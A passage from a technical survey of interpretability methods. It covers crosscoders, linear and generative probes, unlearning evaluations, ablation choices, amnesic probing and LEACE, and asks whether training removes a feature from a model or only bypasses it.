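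$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{A} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{B} \rVert\right),$$

which can produce two kinds of error. Since the penalty treats both models alike, it can make a feature seem to vanish as easily as it can make one seem new.

Minder and colleagues call one of these errors complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 1.0 to the state of the original model and 0.1 to that of the trained model, and that $f_j$ is 1. With a penalty weight of 0.3, the crosscoder's length $d$ for each model minimises $(c - d)^2 + 0.3d$, where $c$ is the true contribution. This gives $d = c - 0.15$, or zero if that is negative. The length is therefore 0.85 for the original model and 0 for the trained model, so a feature that training had weakened to a tenth of its strength would appear to be gone.

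The other error, latent decoupling, splits one shared feature into several latents. A single latent with vectors for both models adds $f_j(\lVert d_j^{A} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{B} \rVert)$ to the penalty. Two latents that fire on the same inputs, each with a vector for only one model, add the same total, so the penalty does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of latents, one exclusive to the base model and one to the chat model, that pointed in exactly the same direction. Someone looking for removed features would conclude from such a pair that training had deleted one feature and created another.

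To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. It takes a latent that seems to be missing from one model and finds the multiple $\beta$ of its vector, as it appears in the other model, that best fits the first model's states. For a feature that seems to have vanished from model B,

$$\beta_j^{B} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{A} - h^{B}(x_i) \right\rVert^2 .$$

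Dividing $\beta_j^{B}$ by the same quantity for model A gives a ratio. A value near zero means the feature is absent from B, and a value near one means it is equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation on the part of B's states that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct reveals complete shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstructed part reveals decoupling.

Changing the penalty prevents most of these errors. A BatchTopK crosscoder limits how many latents can be active across a batch of inputs and does not penalise the lengths of their vectors. As a result, weak contributions no longer shrink to zero, and splitting a feature into two latents counts twice towards the limit. Most of the latents that this crosscoder assigned only to the chat model passed the scaling check.

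The latents that the BatchTopK crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chat model also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the top 3,176, added half of them at a time to the base model's states, and ran the results through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first nine response tokens they measured, adding the more specific half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while adding the less specific half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the same ranking did not separate important latents from unimportant ones.

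A better penalty does not make the list of latents complete. Over full responses, all the latents of either crosscoder closed 59% of the gap. The part of the chat model's states that the crosscoders could not reconstruct closed slightly more, so a feature may be missing from both lists and still affect what the model writes.

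## Whether a probe can still read the feature

The firing test measures only neurons or latents chosen in advance, so it misses a feature represented elsewhere. A probe doesn't require that choice, because training can find the feature in whatever direction now represents it.

### Running the test

The usual probe is a logistic regression. For a state $h$, it computes

$$p = \sigma_s(w \cdot h + b),$$

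the probability that the feature is present. Training adjusts only the direction $w$ and the offset $b$, while the network itself stays fixed.

The researcher first chooses which layers and token position to probe. Results can differ between layers, so it is safest to probe several. The position determines which feature the probe tests. Once an insult has appeared in the text, a toxicity probe can succeed just by detecting it. To test whether the model represents an insult it is about to write, the researcher has to probe the state before the first toxic word.

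The researcher labels a set of inputs by whether the feature is present, trains the probe on the activations from some of these inputs, and tests it on the rest. If variants of the same text appear in both sets, the probe can pass the test by memorizing the text.

A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) points out that accuracy reflects both what the network represents and what the probe learned from its labels. The paper cites earlier work in which, on some tasks, probes trained on random labels scored about as well as probes trained on real ones.

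Shuffling the training labels and repeating the procedure shows how high a probe can score by chance with the same amount of data. Matched controls, such as two paraphrases that both lack the feature, show how much of the score comes from differences in wording. A randomly initialised copy of the network shows how much comes from the architecture, since even random weights preserve much of the information in the input.

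For telling removal from bypassing, the most important comparison is with a retrained, retain-only model. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, call the difference the forgetting gap:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{acc}(\text{unlearned model}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{retrained model}).$$

If the gap is zero, the probe has found nothing that training should have removed, even if both models score 90%.

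Jin and Rinard propose a baseline that needs no second language model. Their example is a transformer trained on programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text shows only the first and last grids, and the probe is trained to read the ones in between. For the baseline, they keep the network and the programs but recompute the labels as if the commands meant something else. If the probe reads the real grids better than the invented ones, some of its accuracy must come from the network, provided the invented labels are no harder to learn. The method suits artificial languages best, because it is hard to say what ordinary text would look like if its words followed different rules.

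### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher can reuse a probe fitted to the original model, called a frozen probe, or fit a new one to the trained model's activations.

If training adds an offset $\delta$ to every state, the frozen probe's score changes by $w \cdot \delta$ on every input. The inputs keep their order, but they may all end up on one side of the threshold. The threshold of 0.5 failed this way in the one-neuron example, and choosing a new threshold fixes the problem. If training has also changed the feature's direction, the researcher has to refit $w$ as well.

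| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | What the pair of results suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The information is still there in its old form |
| Fails | Succeeds | The information has shifted or changed direction, and later layers that relied on the old form may miss it |
| Fails | Fails | This kind of probe, with this much data, cannot find the feature at this layer and position |
| Succeeds | Fails | The new probe probably had too little training data |

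If a frozen probe can no longer read a feature, that is poor evidence that the feature was removed. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) refit their probe every 25 steps while training a model against it, because the feature's direction moved as the model changed.

Even if an existing probe and a newly trained one both fail, the information may still be there. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a small open language model, until it had learned a secret string. They then applied a probe that recognized text the model had memorized during pretraining. It scored 52% on the secret at one depth and 50% at all others. Next they injected five secrets and fitted new probes, testing each on a secret it had not seen. These reached 51%, below the 68% that a probe achieved when separating two sets of decoys. The model had learned the strings, but they shared no linear feature that a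 probe could find.

### A signature of memorized text

Rupa and Andy's main experiment concerns text memorized during pretraining. Pythia-70M reproduces the start of the MIT software licence almost exactly when given its opening words. A probe can easily separate the model's states on this text from its states on a paraphrase, but it may be detecting only the difference in wording. Rupa and Andy therefore tested whether a probe trained on several memorized texts could identify another that was not in its training data.

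They prepared three versions of each text: the memorized original (M) and two paraphrases in the same style that the model does not reproduce (C and D). They put each of 24 neutral openings in front of every version and recorded the state at the last token after each layer. They then left out one text, trained a logistic regression to separate M from C on the others, and tested it on the 24 M and 24 C variants of the left-out text. They repeated this for every text and averaged the results to get the leave-one-out accuracy at depth $d$, $\mathrm{LOO}_{\text{true}}(d)$.

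Running the same procedure on C and D gives $\mathrm{LOO}_{\text{pure}}(d)$, which measures how well a probe can separate two versions that the model has not memorized. The difference is the memorization-specific gap,

$$g_d = \mathrm{LOO}_{\text{true}}(d) - \mathrm{LOO}_{\text{pure}}(d).$$

After Pythia's last layer, for example, the two accuracies were 0.992 and 0.455, a gap of 0.537. Averaged over layers, the gap was +0.35 in Pythia-70M, +0.19 in GPT-2 medium and +0.30 in Mistral-7B. Subtracting the second accuracy is necessary because it reached about 0.7 in GPT-2 medium and 0.8 in Mistral, well above the 0.5 that a shuffled-label test gives.

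These results come from only five to eight texts per model, and at least half of the texts for the two smaller models were software licences. The MIT licence grants permission, but both of its paraphrases refuse it, so a probe that detected refusal could separate M from C but not C from D. The correction would not account for this. Two other results make it unlikely that refusal explains the whole effect. In GPT-2 medium, the probe also recognised code, web boilerplate and placeholder Latin. Rupa and Andy also ran a larger test on Pythia with 30 texts from its training data, using other documents from the same data as controls. The gap in that test peaked at 0.413, though 28 of the 30 texts came from GitHub.

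A randomly initialised Pythia had an average gap of +0.188, against +0.323 for the trained model on the same seven texts, so more than half of the average gap may not depend on training. The two networks differed more in where the gap appeared. It fell from 0.327 after the first layer to −0.042 after the last in the random network, while in the trained network it peaked at 0.643 after the fourth layer and was still 0.241 after the last. The gap in the later layers is therefore better evidence of memorization. Word choice probably matters too. When Rupa and Andy matched the vocabulary of memorized and control continuations, the probe's accuracy was only 0.59 to 0.73.

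To find out whether the model needs this direction to recite the texts, they removed it from the states after the fourth layer:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction scaled to length one. The gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161. Recall, measured as the average log-probability of the memorized text, fell by at most 0.116 nats per token, which lowers a typical token's probability by about 11%. The model went on reciting. However, part of the signal had returned by the sixth layer, so removing one direction at one layer does not rule out that recitation depends on a version of the feature that later layers rebuild.

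### The same probe after unlearning

Rupa and Andy next tested five published unlearning methods on a four-layer transformer that had learned one secret sentence. Besides gradient ascent, they tried negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the secret as a rejected answer, much as DPO does, and SimNPO, a simpler variant. The other two were representation misdirection (RMU), which disturbs the hidden states on the secret, and refusal tuning, which teaches the model to decline. All except gradient ascent stopped the model from producing the secret, but the probe still scored 100% after each of the five.

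A probe's 100% score on a model with only one secret is weaker evidence than it seems, because no other secret can be held out for testing and the probe can score 100% by recognising the sentence. A version with nine secrets allowed a proper leave-one-out test. Rupa and Andy used MEMIT, a method that edits the weights storing an association, to reduce the probability of the secrets from 0.978 to less than 0.0001, and the probe still scored 100%.

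They also trained the nine-secret model to imitate a "teacher", a network of the same design that had never memorized the secrets. The imitator's outputs became very close to the teacher's, and the probability of the secrets fell to 0.000026. However, at each network's best layer, the probe scored 0.922 on the imitator and 0.661 on the teacher. Because the teacher's score is a baseline for real absence, this is the study's clearest case of a model that behaves as if it had never learned something but still represents it.

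The results on Pythia-70M are harder to interpret.

| Method | Drop in recall (nats per token) | Perplexity on other text | Probe accuracy after the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 10,199 | 0.929 |
| NPO | 18.99 | 491 | 0.929 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 285 | 0.857 |
| Refusal tuning | 1.05 | 241 | 0.929 |

Gradient ascent ruined the model and RMU barely affected recall, so only NPO and refusal tuning are useful tests. The probe read the signature as well after either method as before. The scores are coarse because there are only seven memorized texts and seven controls, so 0.929 means 13 of 14 correct and 0.857 means 12. There is also no Pythia model retrained without these texts, so the score the probe would get on a model that had never seen them is unknown.

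### When a probe is reliably wrong

Rupa and Andy also developed probe-geometry alignment (PGA), which trains a model against the probe by penalising the difference between memorized and control texts along the probe's current direction. After this training, a newly fitted probe at Pythia's last layer misclassified every held-out text. A probe with no information should score about 50%, so a score of zero does not indicate complete erasure. Reversing this probe's answers would classify every text correctly.

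They therefore recommend a corrected score,

$$\mathrm{acc}^{\pm} = \max(\mathrm{acc},\, 1 - \mathrm{acc}).$$

In GPT-2 medium, removing a two-dimensional subspace with a variant of PGA gave a raw accuracy of 0.061 and a corrected accuracy of 0.939. In the nine-secret transformer, the correction changed the score at the last layer from 0.189 to 0.811.

The corrected score can't fall below 0.5, so even an uninformative probe averages more than that. In simulations, an uninformative probe averaged 0.656 with seven texts and 0.572 with thirty. Rupa and Andy therefore compare the score with a permutation null. They shuffle the labels 200 times, calculate the corrected score each time, and use the 95th percentile as the threshold. For the best score across Pythia's second to sixth layers, the threshold was 0.929. Under their main leave-one-out protocol, the PGA model scored an average of 0.893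 at the last layer over four training runs. The threshold for a single layer would be lower than 0.929, which is for the best of five, but 0.893 is still not clear evidence that information survived.

Rupa and Andy conclude that PGA reversed the readout and left the classes separable. They refitted the probe, which gives some reason to doubt this. If the feature had only changed sign, a frozen probe would give wrong answers, but a refitted one would learn the new sign. A refitted probe can be wrong every time only if each held-out text differs from its control in the opposite direction to the average difference for the other texts.

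The probe reads each left-out text in reverse when the differences average zero. Suppose three memorized texts differ from their controls by +2, −1 and −1 along some direction. If the first is left out, the other two average −1, which has the wrong sign for the first. If the second or third is left out, the other two average +0.5, which is also the wrong sign. The raw accuracy is 0 and the corrected accuracy is 1, even though the three texts have no shared difference and the probe would be useless on a fourth. Since PGA pushes the differences towards zero, this may explain some of the reversed readings.

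Other token positions provide better evidence that information survived PGA. PGA constrained only the last token, and a probe on the average of all positions still scored 0.914 to 0.955 in the third to fifth layers. When Rupa and Andy extended the training to these averages, a linear probe's score fell to between 0.548 and 0.568. The strongest nonlinear classifier still reached 0.70 to 0.79, but choosing the best of several classifiers also raises the score expected by chance.

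### Image classes that stay separable

Image classifiers make the comparison with a retrained model practical. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* made networks forget whole classes, froze everything below the final layer, and trained a new final layer on all the classes. The table gives the new layer's accuracy on one forgotten class. Before their final layers were replaced, the unlearned models recognised at most 3.8% of that class's images.

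| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 60.8% |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4% | 85.2% | 46.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 58.0% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 55.6% |
| UNSIR | 85.3% | 73.6% | 61.2% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 58.0% |
| SVD | 61.8% | 67.0% | 60.4% |

Without the retrained models as a baseline, every method would seem to have left the class in place. All six methods leave the class more readable than retraining does on Tiny-ImageNet, but only three do on CIFAR-10 and none does on CIFAR-100. A single CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so small differences there mean little. A network can evidently learn features from the other classes that also separate the one it never saw.

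In the same experiments, the outputs changed at the final layer. In the unlearned models, its weights for the forgotten class no longer pointed towards that class's average features, while its weights for the other classes still matched theirs. Applying the unlearning methods to the final layer alone usually produced about the same outputs as applying them to the whole network. When only the final layer is changed, the features below it are identical to the original ones, so both a frozen and a refitted probe must read the class as well as before.

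Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, ran a similar probe on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, a ResNet-18. Their retrained model scored 45% on the forgotten class, compared with 77% in the table. They trained the probe for just ten epochs and started their networks from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, and either choice could have affected the result. A retrained model's score from one study therefore can't serve as the baseline for another. In their study, SCRUB scored 46%, close to the retrained model's score, while four other methods that had stopped the model from predicting the class scored 70% to 83%.

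SCRUB matched the retrained model on the probe but not on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images relative to one another. A score of 1 means the arrangements are the same. On the forgotten class, Yong and colleagues found that retrained models scored between about 0.78 and 0.84 against each other, while SCRUB scored 0.52 against them. SCRUB had therefore changed the network in ways that retraining would not, but because CKA covers the whole representation, the mismatch may reflect damage unrelated to remembering the class.

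Yu and colleagues' probes separated the forgotten class from all the others across seven datasets. They scored up to 15.4 percentage points higher on unlearned models than on retrained ones. Some high scores came from models whose outputs showed that they had not forgotten the class. After ordinary fine-tuning on a set of COVID-19 X-rays, for instance, the probe scored 96.2%, but the model still correctly classified 91.8% of the images it was meant to forget. For individual images chosen at random, the probe scored about 50%. This is weak evidence of removal, because those images may have had no common feature for a probe to find in the original model either.

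### Nonlinear and generative probes

A linear probe can miss a feature that a more flexible one finds, as happened in Samanta and colleagues' autoencoders. But a more powerful probe can also learn more of the task by itself, as Jin and Rinard describe. A flexible probe therefore needs the same comparisons with null results as a linear one, run with the flexible probe itself.

Generative probes produce text from the hidden states. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) retrained a separate copy of a model's final matrix, which turns hidden states into token scores, for each layer. They trained each copy on 80% of the questions and answers that the model was supposed to forget, then used it to answer the remaining 20%. One question asked in which year a television presenter had hosted a stag party. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the copy trained for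 layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

The generative probe changed the ranking of the methods on questions about dangerous biology. RMU had looked best on multiple-choice questions, and earlier linear probes had found little in its hidden states, but the generative probe recovered more from them than those results suggested. A model can fail to pick the correct answer from four options even when its hidden states contain enough information to produce a correct written answer.

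Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a network can hide information from its own output. Let $W$ be the final matrix and $v$ a direction in the hidden state. If $Wv$ has the same value for every token, moving the state along $v$ raises all the token scores equally, and the output probabilities don't change. More generally, let $\varepsilon$ measure how unequal the effects on the scores are. Let $S$ be the sensitive content, $R$ the hidden state, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the context. If $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for each value of $S$, and the noise along $v$ is Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$ and independent of $S$ and $C$, then

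$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, or how much one variable reveals about another, and $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely the averages are spread. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the next token reveals nothing about $S$ beyond what the context does, but the lower bound on what the hidden state reveals stays the same. The theorem establishes that such networks are possible, but whether unlearning produces them has to be tested by experiment.

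The decoder experiments leave that question partly open because they include no results for a retrained model. A decoder has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, so it can learn a good deal from its own training set. In one benchmark, that set came from 400 questions about 20 invented authors. Unless the split kept each author's questions together, the decoder could have learned about an author from the training questions and used that information on the test questions. Running the same decoder on a model that was never trained on these authors would show how much it learned this way.

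### Readable does not mean used

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) tested whether a network uses what a probe can read. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. They could calculate each position's depth, which is the number of open brackets, and the distance between any two brackets in the nesting structure.

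Probes could partly read both quantities, with predictions that had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth and 0.35 with the true distance. Deleting the depth direction had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Deleting an eight-dimensional subspace for distance lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while deleting random subspaces of the same size lowered it by 48.5 on average. In contrast, when Sharma and colleagues blocked the second layer's attention to the matching bracket, accuracy fell by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked attention to a random position.

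However, the network does seem to use the probe's directions earlier. It sets its attention weights by comparing query and key vectors, which it computes from the states. Removing the probe's directions from these vectors lowered the attention on the matching bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, from about 0.98. The probes had read states from the final block, after its attention had found the bracket, so deleting the directions there may have come too late. The accuracy score also measures only the choice of closing bracket, which doesn't require depth. Depth could still help predict when a bracket has to close because the string has reached its maximum depth.

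Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that a probe can read information that doesn't affect the model's answer, and can fail to read information that does. They studied a vision transformer trained to count shapes, which has a token for each patch of the image and a separate CLS token used to produce the answer. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the token of a single shape with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token with one from another image didn't change the answer. This is partly due to the architecture, since patch tokens can't affect the CLS token after the last attention layer.

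In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the same kind of token. Yet when Huang and Chang copied one of these tokens from an image with two shapes into an image with one shape, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. The probes may have had too little data, since they trained on about 750 images and each state had 768 coordinates. A researcher who relied on the probes would have dismissed tokens that affected the answer.

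No one had trained either of these networks to stop using a feature, so it is normal for a network to contain information that a probe can read but the network does not use. Finding such information after detoxification does not show that the training bypassed it. The original model may not have used it either, so the researcher needs to test for its use both before and after training.

### Whether an unused feature is still a risk

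One could argue that it hardly matters whether the model uses the feature. If any classifier can still read the feature, an outsider can exploit it, or the model may start using it again.

The reply is strongest when the activations leave the owner's control. Yu and colleagues study vertical federated learning, in which several organisations hold different data about the same cases and send their networks' activations to a partner that holds the labels. The partner can train a probe on those activations, so any information the probe can read has already leaked, whether or not the joint model uses it. Even then, unlearning has failed only to the extent that the probe reads more than it would from the retrained baseline.

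If a behaviour is unwanted, it matters that a probe can still read the feature if this makes the behaviour easier to restore. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 models on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until the models recognised 90% of that class's test images.

| Model | Probe accuracy on the forgotten class | Runs that recovered | Epochs to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
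| Retrained | 45% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 |
| SSD | 70% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 70% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 |
| Amnesiac | 75% | 0 of 3 | none |
| SCRUB | 46% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 |

SSD and POUR-D fit the reply, since the forgotten class was more readable than in the retrained model and came back sooner. Amnesiac does not fit, because it had the highest probe score in the table and the class never came back. The class came back fastest with SCRUB, but accuracy on all the other classes fell to zero, and a model that gave every image the forgotten label would produce the same result. The table covers too few methods to establish a general relationship, but it shows that probe accuracy alone is an unreliable guide to how easily a class returns.

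A more direct test is to make the information harder to read and see whether relearning slows down. Reisizadeh and colleagues added a term to NPO that penalizes any information a generative probe can recover from the hidden states. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on some of the forgotten news articles, the model scored 26.8 for word-for-word recall, against 41.5 with NPO alone. But on the questions about invented authors, both methods scored 20.4 after relearning.

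## What changes when the feature is ablated

Ablation tests whether a network uses a feature that a probe can read, by measuring how the output changes when the feature is removed. A large change means the output depended on the deleted part, or on something else that the deletion damaged. A small change may mean the network doesn't use the feature, but it could also have several other causes.

### Three ablations for three questions

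Ablating the feature in the original model tests whether it caused the unwanted behaviour. If toxicity stays the same, the feature may only have accompanied toxic text, and losing it would not explain the improvement. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* reports a similar test, in which subtracting a multiple of the toxicity probe's direction from the last layer lowered toxicity in all four original models, for instance from 0.488 to 0.260 in Gemma-2-2B. But this method subtracts the same amount whether or not the direction is present, so it can push a state well past neutral. The result therefore shows that the direction can control toxicity, but not that its natural level caused the toxicity.

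Ablating the same feature in the trained model tests whether the output still depends on it. If training only weakened the feature, ablating it should reduce whatever is left of the behaviour.

Ablating the suspected bypass in the trained model tests whether the bypass is suppressing the behaviour. If the behaviour returns, the mechanism that produces it must still be present.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose a single earlier neuron produces the shift of (−0.5, 0). Deleting the toxic neuron from the trained model still changes nothing, but deleting the earlier neuron returns the triggering state to (0.9, 0.3), and the toxic neuron fires at 0.4 again. If training had instead set the toxic neuron's key to zero, no deletion would make it fire again.

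| What training did | Ablating the feature in the trained model | Ablating the bypass or canceller |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed the feature | No change | Behaviour returns |
| Left it firing but made a later component cancel it | Little change, if the canceller responds to the feature | Behaviour returns |
| Attenuated it | The remaining behaviour falls | Nothing to ablate |
| Removed it | No change | Behaviour does not return |

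Ablating only the feature can't show whether it was removed or bypassed. Telling these apart requires the test in the last column, which the researcher can run only after finding the bypass. This is hard in GPT-2 because tens of thousands of neurons each contribute a tiny part of the shift, and deleting them all would destroy the model.

### What to put in the component's place

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and need not be a neutral state for the component. In GPT-2, for example, an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activation. If such a neuron promotes toxic text, setting it to zero raises its activation and pushes the residual stream slightly towards toxicity.

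Mean ablation replaces the component's value with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's value on a randomly chosen other input. Like zero ablation, both remove all the information the component carried about the current input. They can also do further harm, which Li and Janson (2024) call spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. The replacement value may make later layers treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other components and produce a state that never occurred in training.

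To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least damage. If $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is the normal output and $\mathcal{M}_A(x, a)$ is the output with component $A$ held at $a$, optimal ablation uses

$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(x,a),\, \mathcal{M}(x)\big).$$

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with a constant, which carries no information about the input, so any extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing, where the replacement value misleads the rest of the network. Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under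 mean ablation. Most of the damage under these common methods was therefore a side effect of the replacement value.

However, optimal ablation is unsuitable for finding a bypass that is the same on every input. The earlier neuron in the example always adds (−0.5, 0), so mean and resample ablation replace its output with the same value. Optimal ablation would also choose this value, because it leaves the model's output unchanged. Of these four methods, only zero ablation removes the shift. Since GPT-2's shift is also close to constant, mean ablation in the trained model could miss it entirely. The replacement value has to come from the model before training, which makes the test a form of activation patching.

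### Removing a direction

A researcher ablates a direction $w$ by projecting it out, which means subtracting the part of the state that lies along it, as Rupa and Andy did with the memorization direction. With $w$ = (1, 0), the state (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). This is zero ablation applied to a direction, and it has the same weakness. If ordinary states average 5 along $w$, zero is an unusual value, and setting that component to 5 is safer.

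When the ablated direction comes from a probe, researchers call the test amnesic probing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says the test assumes that a probe can decode the property and that the erasure method can remove it without removing anything else. Most problems with the test come from the second assumption.

One projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the same property along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions it uses, trains another on what remains, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

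In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to erase one grammatical property at a time from the final states of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions to measure the harm from losing any directions at all. In a second control, they gave the correct labels of the erased property back to the model and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

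A linear probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Yet erasing this information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing the type of named entity, such as a person or place, lowered it from 94.0% to 83.1%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 92.6%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much erasure reduced word-prediction accuracy.

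These figures come from runs in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.4. So a property that looks unused on one kind of input can look slightly useful on another.

INLP also deletes many directions. To remove grammatical relations, such as subject and object, it deleted 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional states. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and compared INLP with two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE (described in the next part). Mean projection deletes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average state and the average of the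 others. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after erasure, with the random-direction control in brackets. Accuracy before erasure was 94.1%.

| Property erased | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

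For two of the three properties, INLP did less harm than random deletion, so its large effects are no evidence that BERT uses those properties. The gentler methods do support that conclusion, but their effects are far smaller. For grammatical relations, the loss falls from 85 points to between 7 and 15.

### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that erases a concept from a set of states with a formula and no iterative training. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. Let $X$ be the state and $Z$ the concept label. LEACE first rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, with a whitening matrix $W$. It then removes the directions that covary with the label and reverses the rescaling:

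$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $P$ projects onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between state and label, and $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the states of any affine map that erases the concept in this sense.

After the ablation, every class has the same average state. This is equivalent to zero covariance between state and label. It is also equivalent to saying that, for any convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This is because a linear predictor's average score for a class depends only on that class's average state, so equal averages give every class the same average score. With a convex loss, variation around that score cannot reduce the expected loss.

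LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, while INLP removed 360 and still left the tags partly readable. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses this information, because INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

LEACE changes a model's internal states little enough that it can be applied at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing. The researcher fits the erasure for each layer in order, using states already changed by the earlier erasures. In the language model LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part-of-speech information raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. In Pythia 6.9B, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57. A model that predicted tokens only from their frequency would have a loss of 2.66, so part of Pythia's loss must come from disruption beyond the missing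 part-of-speech information.

The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser, and it covers only linear predictors, while the layers that follow are nonlinear. For example, if states with the concept sit at −2 and 2 along some direction, and states without it sit at −1 and 1, both groups average zero and LEACE has nothing to remove. Yet two ReLU neurons with opposite input weights can compute the distance from zero and separate the groups perfectly. If scrubbing leaves a behaviour intact, the network may be using the concept in a nonlinear form like this.

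### When the probe finds the wrong feature

A probe trained to predict a concept may also rely on features that merely correlate with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the concept's own feature alone classifies every example correctly.

The argument concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if training continues long enough. Suppose another feature agrees with the concept among the examples nearest the boundary. Giving that feature some weight moves those examples further from the boundary and increases the margin, so the training objective improves even though accuracy was already perfect.

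We can show the damage from ablation with just two coordinates. The first is positive when a text is rude, and the second is positive when it is about politics. A model has to recognise political texts, and it does this using only the sign of the second coordinate. In a sample of 100 texts, most of the political ones are rude.

| Texts | Rude | Political | State | After projecting out the probe | After LEACE |
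|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Yes | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| 10 | Yes | No | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (1.6, −1.6) |
| 10 | No | Yes | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−1.6, 1.6) |
| 40 | No | No | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.4, −0.4) |

A rudeness probe that used only the first coordinate would classify every text correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally, with $w$ = (0.71, 0.71), also classifies every text correctly but has a margin of 1.41, so training produces the second probe.

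Projecting out $w$ moves 80 of the 100 texts to (0, 0), where the model does no better than chance, so its accuracy falls from 100% to about 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the model had been using rudeness. The projection also doesn't completely remove rudeness, since the polite and rude texts among the other 20 are still far apart.

The two controls don't reveal the mistake either. In a state with hundreds of coordinates, removing random directions would rarely affect the politics feature, so the harm would look specific to the projection. Giving the rudeness labels back would restore full accuracy, because at (0, 0) the rude texts are exactly the political ones.

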